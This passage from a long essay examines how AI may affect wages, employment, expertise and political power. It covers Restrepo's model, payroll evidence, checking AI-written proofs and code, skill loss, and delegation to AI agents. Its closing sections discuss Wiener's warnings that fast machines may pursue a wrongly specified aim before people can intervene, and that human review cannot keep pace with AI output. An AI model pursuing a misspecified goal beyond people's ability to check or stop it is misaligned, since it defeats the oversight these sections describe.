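Some economists reply that people will always have something worth selling, because of a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, provided that each does more of what it is relatively good at.

Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or 200 letters in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or ten letters. The system is 100 times as fast at contracts but only 20 times as fast at letters, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters. If she spends the hour writing ten letters, she frees three minutes of the system's time, in which it can draft five more contracts, compared with the one she could have drafted herself.

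The person can therefore sell her work, but nobody will pay more for her ten letters than three minutes of the system's time costs. If the system costs $10 an hour to run, she can earn at most 50 cents an hour. If computing power is so scarce that the system costs $1,000 an hour, she could earn up to $50 an hour.

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything, because companies would use their limited chips for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people. He also warned that companies running AI might outbid people for energy and other resources.

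That warning matters because low pay is much less of a problem if everything is cheap. When the system costs $10 an hour, a contract costs 10 cents, so the 50 cents the person earns in an hour buys five contracts, while she could have drafted only one in that time. If machines made everything she needed as cheaply, she would be better off. But food and housing need land and energy, which data centres also use. If her rent stayed at $1,000 a month, she would have to work 2,000 hours a month to pay it, and a month has only about 730 hours.

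In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei points out that if AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make it pointless for the systems to trade with them. For example, if a system needs four minutes to explain to a person what letters it wants and correct them, but only three to write them itself, it would do better to write them. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells the technology he is warning about.

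### Restrepo's model of work after human-level AI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. (He has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, unless its price rises without limit. His likely examples include producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics.

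In the model, machines eventually share in all the bottleneck work. If only people did a bottleneck task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, so the task would grow more valuable until automating it was worth the computing power. Some supplementary work may stay with people for good, because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, the economy ends up with

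output = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the computing power available, H is the computing power that machines would need to do everything people do, and A is the output per unit of computing power. People are paid for the computing power they save, so their share of all income is H ÷ (Q + H).

Suppose H is 100 units. When Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 9,900, the economy is 50 times as large and workers receive 1% of income, which buys the same amount as before. If half of them then stopped working, output would fall by only 0.5%, which is what Restrepo means by "we would not be missed".

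Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before this technology existed. If they did not, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He admits that the argument fails for wages if production also needs limited resources, such as land, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He adds that even then people would gain overall, since they own the land too. But landlords and tenants are usually different people, so a landlord's gain does not help a tenant whose rent has doubled.

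Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas people today live in a partly automated economy and might lose from further automation. Thompson and his colleagues cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also question whether workers would still be paid what their work adds to output if AI owners became powerful enough to change the rules.

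They also expect computing power to stay scarce for longer than Restrepo assumes. According to figures they cite, the performance that a dollar buys in a microprocessor improved by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms have partly made up for this. A study they mention, of tasks that computer vision could already do, found that human labour would remain cheaper in many cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Costs for language models have fallen differently, so the study may be a poor guide to office work.

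How quickly wages change depends on whether computing power or knowledge of how to automate is scarce. If AI can already do a task but computing power is expensive, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move. If computing power is plentiful and engineers suddenly find out how to automate a task, wages can drop at once. A translator who can also edit and teach may change jobs when machines can translate. In Restrepo's model, her pay falls permanently once machines can do everything she can, because she then earns only what the equivalent computing power costs.

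Other economists have looked for work that would keep its value. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds the assumption that machines can never do some essential physical task at any price, under which human labour remains necessary. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many things people find easy, such as clearing a table, are hard for robots. The assumption is plausible for some years, but the result follows almost directly from it. Amodei thinks that physical work will provide only a short delay, because AI will help people design better robots and will then control those robots.

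*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that the economy will still need people because somebody has to check what the machines do. It argues that human verification is the scarce resource, and that companies using AI agents without it produce work that looks valuable but is not. The need for checking would protect human work only if people check better or more cheaply than another AI system could, or if the law requires a person to take responsibility.

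### Whether AI can fill its own gaps

In the same 2026 essay, Amodei explains why he doubts that workers will recover as they did after earlier changes. When machines do part of a job, people become more productive at the rest. Even if machines do 90% of the job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually machines do nearly everything, as they now do on farms, and people move to other work. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and a few per cent do today.

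He thinks this worked because each technology covered "only a small fraction of the full possible range of human abilities". AI covers far more of them. A graduate who could not find work in finance could once try consulting or law, which need similar general abilities, but AI may reduce demand for beginners in all three at once. He also expects AI to be good at many of the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

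His most interesting argument is that AI companies can automate the tasks their products leave to people. If a machine cannot load its own raw material, somebody has a job loading it, and that job may last for decades. But when an AI system fails at part of a job, its developer can collect examples of that part and train the next model on them, often within months. This seems right for tasks where developers can easily collect examples and score results, such as programming. It is less convincing for work where a good result takes years to recognise, or where the relevant knowledge is held by a few employees who do not want to record it.

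By May 2026 Amodei sounded more hopeful. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a press briefing where Amodei repeated the point about the remaining 10% and credited recent arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok. He also cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, agreed with him and said that capitalist societies are very good at recreating jobs. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could still cause a big disruption.

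Amodei's January essay already made the point about the remaining 10%, although Lichtenberg presents his May remarks as a change of story and suggests that political pressure on Anthropic may have encouraged it. In January, Amodei doubted whether people would keep that 10%, and nothing he said in May settles the question.

Even if people do keep it, their jobs depend on how much more customers buy. Suppose AI cuts the time a lawyer needs for a contract to a tenth, and the price falls by the same proportion. Clients must then order ten times as many contracts to keep the same number of lawyers busy. If they order only four times as many, 60% of the work disappears. In nineteenth-century America, machines took over about 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, but the number of weavers still rose because people had owned very few clothes and bought far more once they were cheap. Farmers did not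 benefit in the same way, because people who can afford ten times as much food do not eat ten times as much.

### What the employment figures show so far

The best evidence on AI and jobs comes from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed these records through June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations AI could affect most, employment was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

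The 19% figure measures the gap in employment between these young people and those in less exposed jobs, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, for example, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Much of the gap could come from people employers never hired.

According to Brookings, a research institute in Washington, studies of this kind match employment records with measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI. A high score means that AI could do many of the occupation's tasks, but it does not show that a particular employer has begun using AI. Something else that affects the same occupations could therefore produce the same pattern.

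Interest rates are one possible explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed them soon after the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. The Federal Reserve raised rates sharply from March 2022, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic then cut back, often by not recruiting beginners. The timing gives this some support, since other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. ChatGPT came out only on 30 November of that year, and hardly any company could have reorganised its work around it by December.

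Interest rates explain the later figures less well. The Federal Reserve began to lower rates in September 2024, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap had widened steadily since August 2025. The effect of rates may be delayed, but we would expect the gap to keep growing for this long if employers were gradually giving more beginners' work to AI.

Remote work is another possible cause. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are office jobs that people can do from home, and beginners learn less without experienced colleagues nearby. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company and found that those who sat near their teammates received about a fifth more feedback on their code. An employer who expects new staff to learn slowly at home may prefer to hire someone who already knows the job. This would explain why only young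 workers are affected. But many companies had called their staff back to the office by 2026, so if remote work were the cause, the gap should have begun to close by then.

Comparing employers would help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. If AI is responsible, the gap should be larger at companies that use it heavily than at similar companies that don't, including in on-site jobs. The gap should also spread to somewhat older workers as AI systems improve, but there is no particular reason to expect this if remote work is the cause.

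If AI does explain most of the gap, the figures fit Wiener's prediction about simple and routine decisions, because beginners make many of these. They also fit Amodei's view that AI improves from the bottom of the ability range upwards. But experienced workers in the same occupations have kept their jobs, and AI may even be making their knowledge more valuable, so the figures are not evidence that AI is becoming a substitute for people in general.

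Radiology shows how wrong a forecast about a single occupation can be. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because within five years machines would read scans better. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year. Average pay was about $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. She cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time looking at images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to order and train their juniors.

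But radiologists are atypical. Ageing populations need more scans, and in most hospitals a doctor has to sign the report, however good the software is. Copywriters have no such protection. The radiologists' example is stronger evidence that a job can survive the automation of its best-known task than that most jobs will.

### Whether institutions would still serve people

People who lose economic importance could also lose political power. Amodei writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole. Workers can strike, and governments depend on their taxes. If a few companies and their machines produced nearly everything, people would lose this leverage even if everyone received a comfortable income.

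Jan Kulveit and five colleagues developed this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it from them. In their view, companies, governments and culture serve people partly because they need people to work, buy, fight, vote and create. As AI takes over more of these activities, each institution has less reason to respond to what people want. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that does not, and a government may favour the AI companies that pay most of its taxes. Change in one institution can speed up change in another, for example when rich companies pay for lobbying and for the media that voters read.

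One reason to expect people to fare better than horses did is that people can vote. Kulveit and his colleagues ask whether the vote would still be worth much once nobody needed the voters. Countries that depend on oil lend some support to their concern, since several of their governments collect little tax from their citizens and allow them few political rights. Norway, the obvious exception, was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it later put much of the money into a publicly owned fund.

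Being needed has not guaranteed people good treatment. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. After the Black Death made labour scarce, wages rose in much of western Europe, but over the following centuries lords in much of eastern Europe tied peasants to the land. Labour gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work. Conversely, pensioners in many countries do well without working, because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Most governments also pay for children's schooling, although children can neither work nor vote. But both groups live among relatives who do work, so they are an imperfect guide to a society in which hardly anybody's labour is needed.

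Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was sceptical for another reason. If developers could cheaply make AI systems that did what their users wanted, he doubted that people would gradually lose power, since their own systems could warn them and act on their behalf. This is a strong reply, but it depends on ordinary people having systems about as capable as those of companies and governments, and being able to act on the warnings. Someone warned that her vote no longer matters still has to find another way to put pressure on those in power.

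Nobody has tested the argument directly, and the payroll figures do not show that labour as a whole has lost its value yet. But the argument still affects when people should act. Restrepo suggests funding a universal income from the gains from AI, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns. Either policy would require AI's owners to give up a great deal of money, and workers would find it easier to insist on it while employers still needed them.

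## What people still contribute, check and learn

Employers will keep needing workers only if people add something to what machines can do alone. In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol lost four games out of five to AlphaGo, a DeepMind program. A DeepMind employee sat across the board from Lee and placed each stone where the program recommended. Nyholm, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether the employee had become an enhanced Go player, since he was making moves that beat the champion.

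Nyholm considers whether AlphaGo extended the man's mind, as a notebook extended Otto's, or only let him behave as if his intelligence had grown. The second seems closer to the truth. Someone using a telescope still has to see, but a child who could read coordinates off a screen would have won the same four games with AlphaGo. This suggests that we can roughly test what users contribute by replacing them with people who know nothing about the subject, or removing them altogether, and seeing whether the results get worse.

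### Teams of people and machines

Chess players spent years testing what people contribute when both sides can consult a computer. Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in such a match in Spain in 1998. Kasparov later recalled that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary games a month earlier, but that this match ended 3–3. Kasparov had been better at calculating tactics, and the computers now did that for both players.

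In the 2005 tournament that two amateurs won, people with ordinary laptops also did better than Hydra, then one of the strongest chess machines. Programs at the time rarely missed short tactical sequences but often misjudged long-term plans, so a person who understood plans could correct them. People had little to correct in later programs, and the best programs now have ratings roughly 700 points above the highest human rating ever. The gap is approximate because programs and people have separate rating lists, but by the standard formula, a player rated 700 points lower would be expected to score fewer than two points in a hundred games.

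To see how such teams did in other work, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To average results from different tasks, they expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the system.

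The results depended on the type of task. When people had to choose among fixed options, teams fell short by 0.27. When they had to create something such as a text or image, teams came out 0.19 ahead. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creating something, however, and the gain could be due to chance. Whether the person or the system was better alone mattered more. Where people were better, the team beat both by 0.46. Where the system was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

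In one of the experiments, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, the system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%.

If the person and the system made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45) and 95% on the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19). A team that always knew which one to believe would be right that often. The bird teams came within 5 points of this limit. The review teams fell 19 points short and would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the system gave.

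Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This would weaken the hope that people will stay useful as supervisors, because overruling a system well would take much the same skill as doing the work.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain, because fewer than a tenth of the comparisons included the AI system working alone. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review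 is slow, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced.

Teams did better when people and AI took different parts of a job than when both worked on all of it. But the studies did not vary this deliberately, and jobs that are easy to divide may differ in other ways that could explain the difference. In all these experiments, the researchers chose the task and decided what counted as doing it well, so we can learn little from them about whether people still add something by making those choices.

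### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People who can't improve an answer may still have to decide whether to accept it. How hard that is depends on the question.

Suppose a teacher asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. A pupil might try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and would succeed only at the twenty-third prime, 83. If a friend suggests 83 × 97, the pupil can check it with one multiplication. With much bigger numbers, finding the factors is far harder than checking them. A phone can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to find them from their product within a lifetime.

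Other answers are at least as hard to check as to find. A driver can easily measure a round trip through 20 towns, but confirming that it is the shortest means ruling out some 60 million billion alternatives. Mathematicians have methods that rule out most of these without examining each one, but then the driver has to trust the method. A programmer can run a program to check that it adds up an invoice correctly, but no single run can show that it has no security flaw. Advice about an operation may take ten years to prove good or bad, and even then the patient will not know how the alternative would have turned out.

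The reader of a mathematical proof has to follow the steps, not invent them, but checking one step in a research paper can take an expert hours. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, has a computer do this checking, and is the nearest anyone has come to Leibniz's idea of settling disputes by calculation. Somebody writes the theorem and the proof in a formal notation, and a fairly small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

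In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company said finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that every number of a certain kind has some property, but mistakenly defines the kind as numbers that are both even and odd. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and Lean will accept a valid proof that proves nothing about the numbers the person had in mind. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the statement and the definitions, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

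### 722 manuscripts in a day

In early 2026 eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, with ten unpublished problems from their own research and a week to solve them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review. The company first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Because there were only ten problems, the mathematicians who set them could read every attempt.

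On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, that each published result took the equivalent of about three hours of heavy computing on average, and that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean.

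OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. One had a wrong sign in its central argument, the kind of error Lean detects, and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

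If each group has one main result, about 216 main results had no formal proof. If each takes an expert a week to check, checking them all would take one person more than four years of work, and no single person knows enough to do it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

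A correct proof can also be useless to its readers. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who had one of his favourite problems solved this way. The colleague could not understand the paper, and said that if a journal had sent it to him as an editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Mathematicians want proofs partly because a good one shows them why something is true and what to try next. A proof that Lean can check but people can't follow establishes the result without giving them that understanding.

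The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing *Scientific American*, that nearly all of the manuscripts came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had also posed some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of questions so specialised or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, people in some cases handed over even the choice of problem, which Bush counted as the creative part, and kept the job of deciding which answers matter.

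### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Readers used to skip some checking when a paper was well written. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that a polished paper once signalled months of effort, so reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thought. AI systems now produce competent prose on demand. One author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a review cycle.

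Software companies have met the same problem with code. In June 2025 one company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before they are added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

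The company reached its target after ten months, when the monthly average had risen from 21.2 pull requests per active developer to 44.3. AI does not explain all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records, allowed for company-wide trends, and put the gain from AI at about 1.46 times.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to read. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. Reviewers left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved many of the others without comment.

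The quality of the code did not visibly suffer. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and follow-up fixes stayed level. Much of the old reviewing may have caught little, or the harm may take longer to appear, since an undiscovered security hole would not show up in either measure. The company's records are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

AI systems can do some of the checking. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes trials at two computer science conferences in 2026, where 35.4% of people who had written theory papers said that an AI review had revealed gaps that took more than an hour to fix. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct.

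AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same passage 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for human reviewers. That makes a second AI reviewer less useful than a second person. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, 4% of errors get past both when they miss errors independently, and 20% when they miss the same ones. The share may be closer to 20% than 4% when the model that checks the work is closely related to the model that wrote it.

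### Learning with an AI system at hand

People need knowledge to catch a machine's mistakes, and they get it mostly by practising. Nyholm argues that AI can hardly change a person's basic potential for intelligence without many generations of evolution, but that how far the person develops this potential depends on having occasions to think. Guest (2025) makes a similar point about calculators in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*. An adult who can already add loses nothing by using one, but a child who uses it to avoid learning to add may never learn. The fourth-grade results in the calculator trials fit this fairly well.

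In a 2023 trial, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI assistance in mathematics practice at a Turkish high school. Nearly a thousand students practised in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes, some could also use a chat assistant much like ChatGPT, and others had a tutoring version that gave hints written by teachers and avoided giving the solution. During practice, students with the ordinary assistant scored 48% higher than those with books alone, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher.

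Everyone then took an exam without help. Students who had practised with the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, so a student who would have got 60 marks got about 50. Those with the tutor scored about the same as the book group, even though the tutor had more than doubled their practice scores. The students with the ordinary assistant did not think they had learned less, so they had no reason to change how they used it.

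*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a similar trial with adults. They randomly assigned 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers need to review AI-written code. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

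Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. However, they chose how to use it, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The trial was also small, and the quiz came immediately afterwards. But the study was done at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant and had no commercial reason to want this result.

Experts may also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using an AI system in some examinations to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who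 had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

This is weaker evidence that AI makes doctors worse than many people have taken it to be. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to become used to the system. In the second period they also did 734 examinations with AI, which raised their total workload by about 74%, and hurried doctors may look less carefully. Even with the system on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than before it was introduced, which suggests that the workload or the patients had changed too. It would also be surprising if someone lost within three months a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. They might well lose the habit of looking carefully, though, which would have the same effect on patients.

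### When losing a skill matters

People have lost many skills to physical tools, mostly without regret. Few drivers can harness a horse, and few people with a washing machine know how to wash a shirt in a river. People have also lost some fitness by driving, which they do miss, and many now pay for a gym to replace the exercise.

A lost skill matters more when the tool may fail and leave no time to relearn it. Guest quotes a warning that no automatic spacecraft is perfectly reliable, and that cosmonauts who have only monitored one are unlikely to do the right thing in an emergency. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, stalled an aeroplane that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. The usual remedy is practice. In 2013 the American aviation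 regulator urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, and in 2015 the US Naval Academy went back to teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy could jam satellite signals.

Losing a skill also matters when people need it to judge the tool, which tends to be true of aids to thought but not of older machines. Someone too weak to dig a trench can still see whether an excavator has dug it in the right place. But checking whether a program is safe takes much the same knowledge as writing it, so someone who has never learned to program can't do it. This makes the quiz results above worrying in a way that the effect of driving on a person's legs is not.

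Society needs only some people who can check a proof or read a scan unaided, just as it needs only some who can repair a bridge. But experts have usually learned by doing simple work as beginners, and employers can now give that work to AI. If fewer firms hire beginners, as the payroll figures for occupations exposed to AI suggest, the shortage of people with these skills would appear only when the present experts retire.

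### Joining brain and computer

Some technologists want to keep people involved by connecting brains directly to computers. Elon Musk, a founder of the implant company Neuralink, has argued that people communicate with machines far too slowly to keep up with AI, and that a faster connection would let them join with it.

So far, speech implants have mainly helped people who cannot speak. A surgeon places a few hundred electrodes on or in the part of the brain that controls the mouth and tongue. When the patient tries to say something, a program converts the electrical activity many times a second into probabilities for different speech sounds. A language model then picks the most likely words.

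Francis Willett and colleagues (2023) worked with a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Sean Metzger and colleagues (2023) worked with a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke, and Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) worked with a man who had ALS.

| Speech | Words per minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | 62 | 24% | 125,000 words |
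| Metzger and colleagues | 78 | 25% | about 1,000 words |
| Card and colleagues | 32 | 2.5% | 125,000 words |
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 | few | unlimited |

Communicating at 32 words a minute is a large gain for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person can already talk several times as fast without brain surgery, and read faster still.

Implants will probably get faster, but the connection may not be what limits people. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving puzzles. A very fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. The senses take in vastly more. If Zheng and Meister are right, people's own thinking is the slow part, and most of the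 capacity of a faster connection would go unused. Their figure depends on what they count, since people may do a lot of thinking that never shows up in behaviour, but it is a reason to doubt that communication speed is the main obstacle.

The speed of a connection also doesn't show who is doing the thinking. The man in Card's trial produced 32 words a minute and decided what to say in every sentence. An executive who dictates at 150 words a minute, asking an AI system to devise a strategy, may decide almost nothing. If an implant had sent AlphaGo's moves to the DeepMind employee's brain, he would have placed the stones sooner but would not have understood Go any better.

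The division is not perfectly clean even in Card's trial, because the language model helps choose the words. When the brain signal is ambiguous, the model favours what people usually say, which may not be what the participant wants to say. He can read the sentence on a screen and reject it. A connection that delivered an AI system's suggestions as if they were the user's own thoughts would remove that step, which might make the suggestions harder to check.

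## Tools that act without step-by-step direction

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that anyone using a machine that works too fast for people to step in had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Somebody has to set a planning machine's aim in advance, and if they set the wrong one, the machine may pursue it very efficiently. Levers and lenses don't need this warning because people direct them as they use them. A worker moving a block with a lever, for example, can stop if the block starts to slip.

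Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. A huge stock of unsellable bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from his son's factory tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father had not specified that his son should stay alive, because any human being would have understood that without being told.

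Wiener wrote that nineteenth-century machines "involved only power" and that people had got used to thinking they could always correct a machine. He accepted that people might in principle understand anything a machine did, but they might take longer to understand it than the machine took to do it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An off switch is similarly useless to someone who does not know when to press it.

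His evidence that machines could surprise their makers was IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The programmer, Arthur Samuel, published a rebuttal in the same journal later that year. He held that a machine has no will of its own and produces nothing that people have not put into it. This fairly describes his program, since he wrote the rules by which it learned. It describes neural networks less well, since their makers cannot list in advance everything the networks will learn to do. And even a machine that does only what its owner told it to do can harm him, as in the bottle factory example.

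### Servants, animals and whole organizations

People delegated work long before they had machines that could plan. Brey points out that until water mills became common in the eleventh century, animals and other people were the only reliable means of getting labour done. He treats both as extensions of whoever directs them. A trainer uses rewards and punishments to teach an animal to respond usefully to cues. Human helpers can also do intelligent work. In Brey's example, a landlord who cannot work out how much rice his fields need hires an expert to calculate the amount and workers to plant it. The expert extends the landlord's mental abilities, and the workers extend his physical ones.

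Whole organizations have served one person in the same way. Brey borrows the word "megamachine" from the historian Lewis Mumford, who applied it to the system of people and equipment that an absolute monarch used to build pyramids and fight wars.

An AI agent resembles an employee more than a tool in that it chooses its own steps. People have benefited for thousands of years from helpers who make their own decisions, so this freedom does not show that an agent will do harm.

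Those helpers were never perfectly obedient, however. Wiener thought that slavery, apart from its cruelty, was contradictory because masters wanted slaves who were both intelligent enough to help and completely subservient. A clever Greek slave must often have directed a less intelligent Roman master. Roman law dealt with part of the problem by limiting the master's financial risk. A master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and if the business failed, creditors could generally claim no more than the fund's value from the master.

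Disobedience has also protected people from those in charge. A clerk can refuse to falsify accounts, and soldiers have refused to fire on crowds. Mumford's megamachine worked only while enough people went along with it. A government staffed by perfectly obedient AI agents would lack this check, which makes the worry about institutions that no longer need people more serious. So total obedience is a poor goal for AI. Like a good employee, an agent would have to understand what an instruction leaves unsaid and refuse to carry out a monstrous one.

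### The principal-agent problem

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem arises when the two have different aims and the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows.

Suppose someone selling a house pays a commission of 6% of the price, and the estate agent keeps 1.5% after sharing the rest with others. If holding out raises the price by $10,000, the seller gains $9,400 but the agent gains only $150, so the agent has little reason to spend another weekend showing the house. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson reported in 2008 that estate agents near Chicago sold their own houses for about 3.7% more than comparable houses they sold for clients, and kept them on the market about nine and a half days longer.

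In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) applies this analysis to AI. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website in a few months. The user has not said whether any website will do, when the agent must report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents. A human manager given the same instruction would face the same gaps. According to a standard American summary of the law that Kolt cites, a principal's control is always incomplete because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

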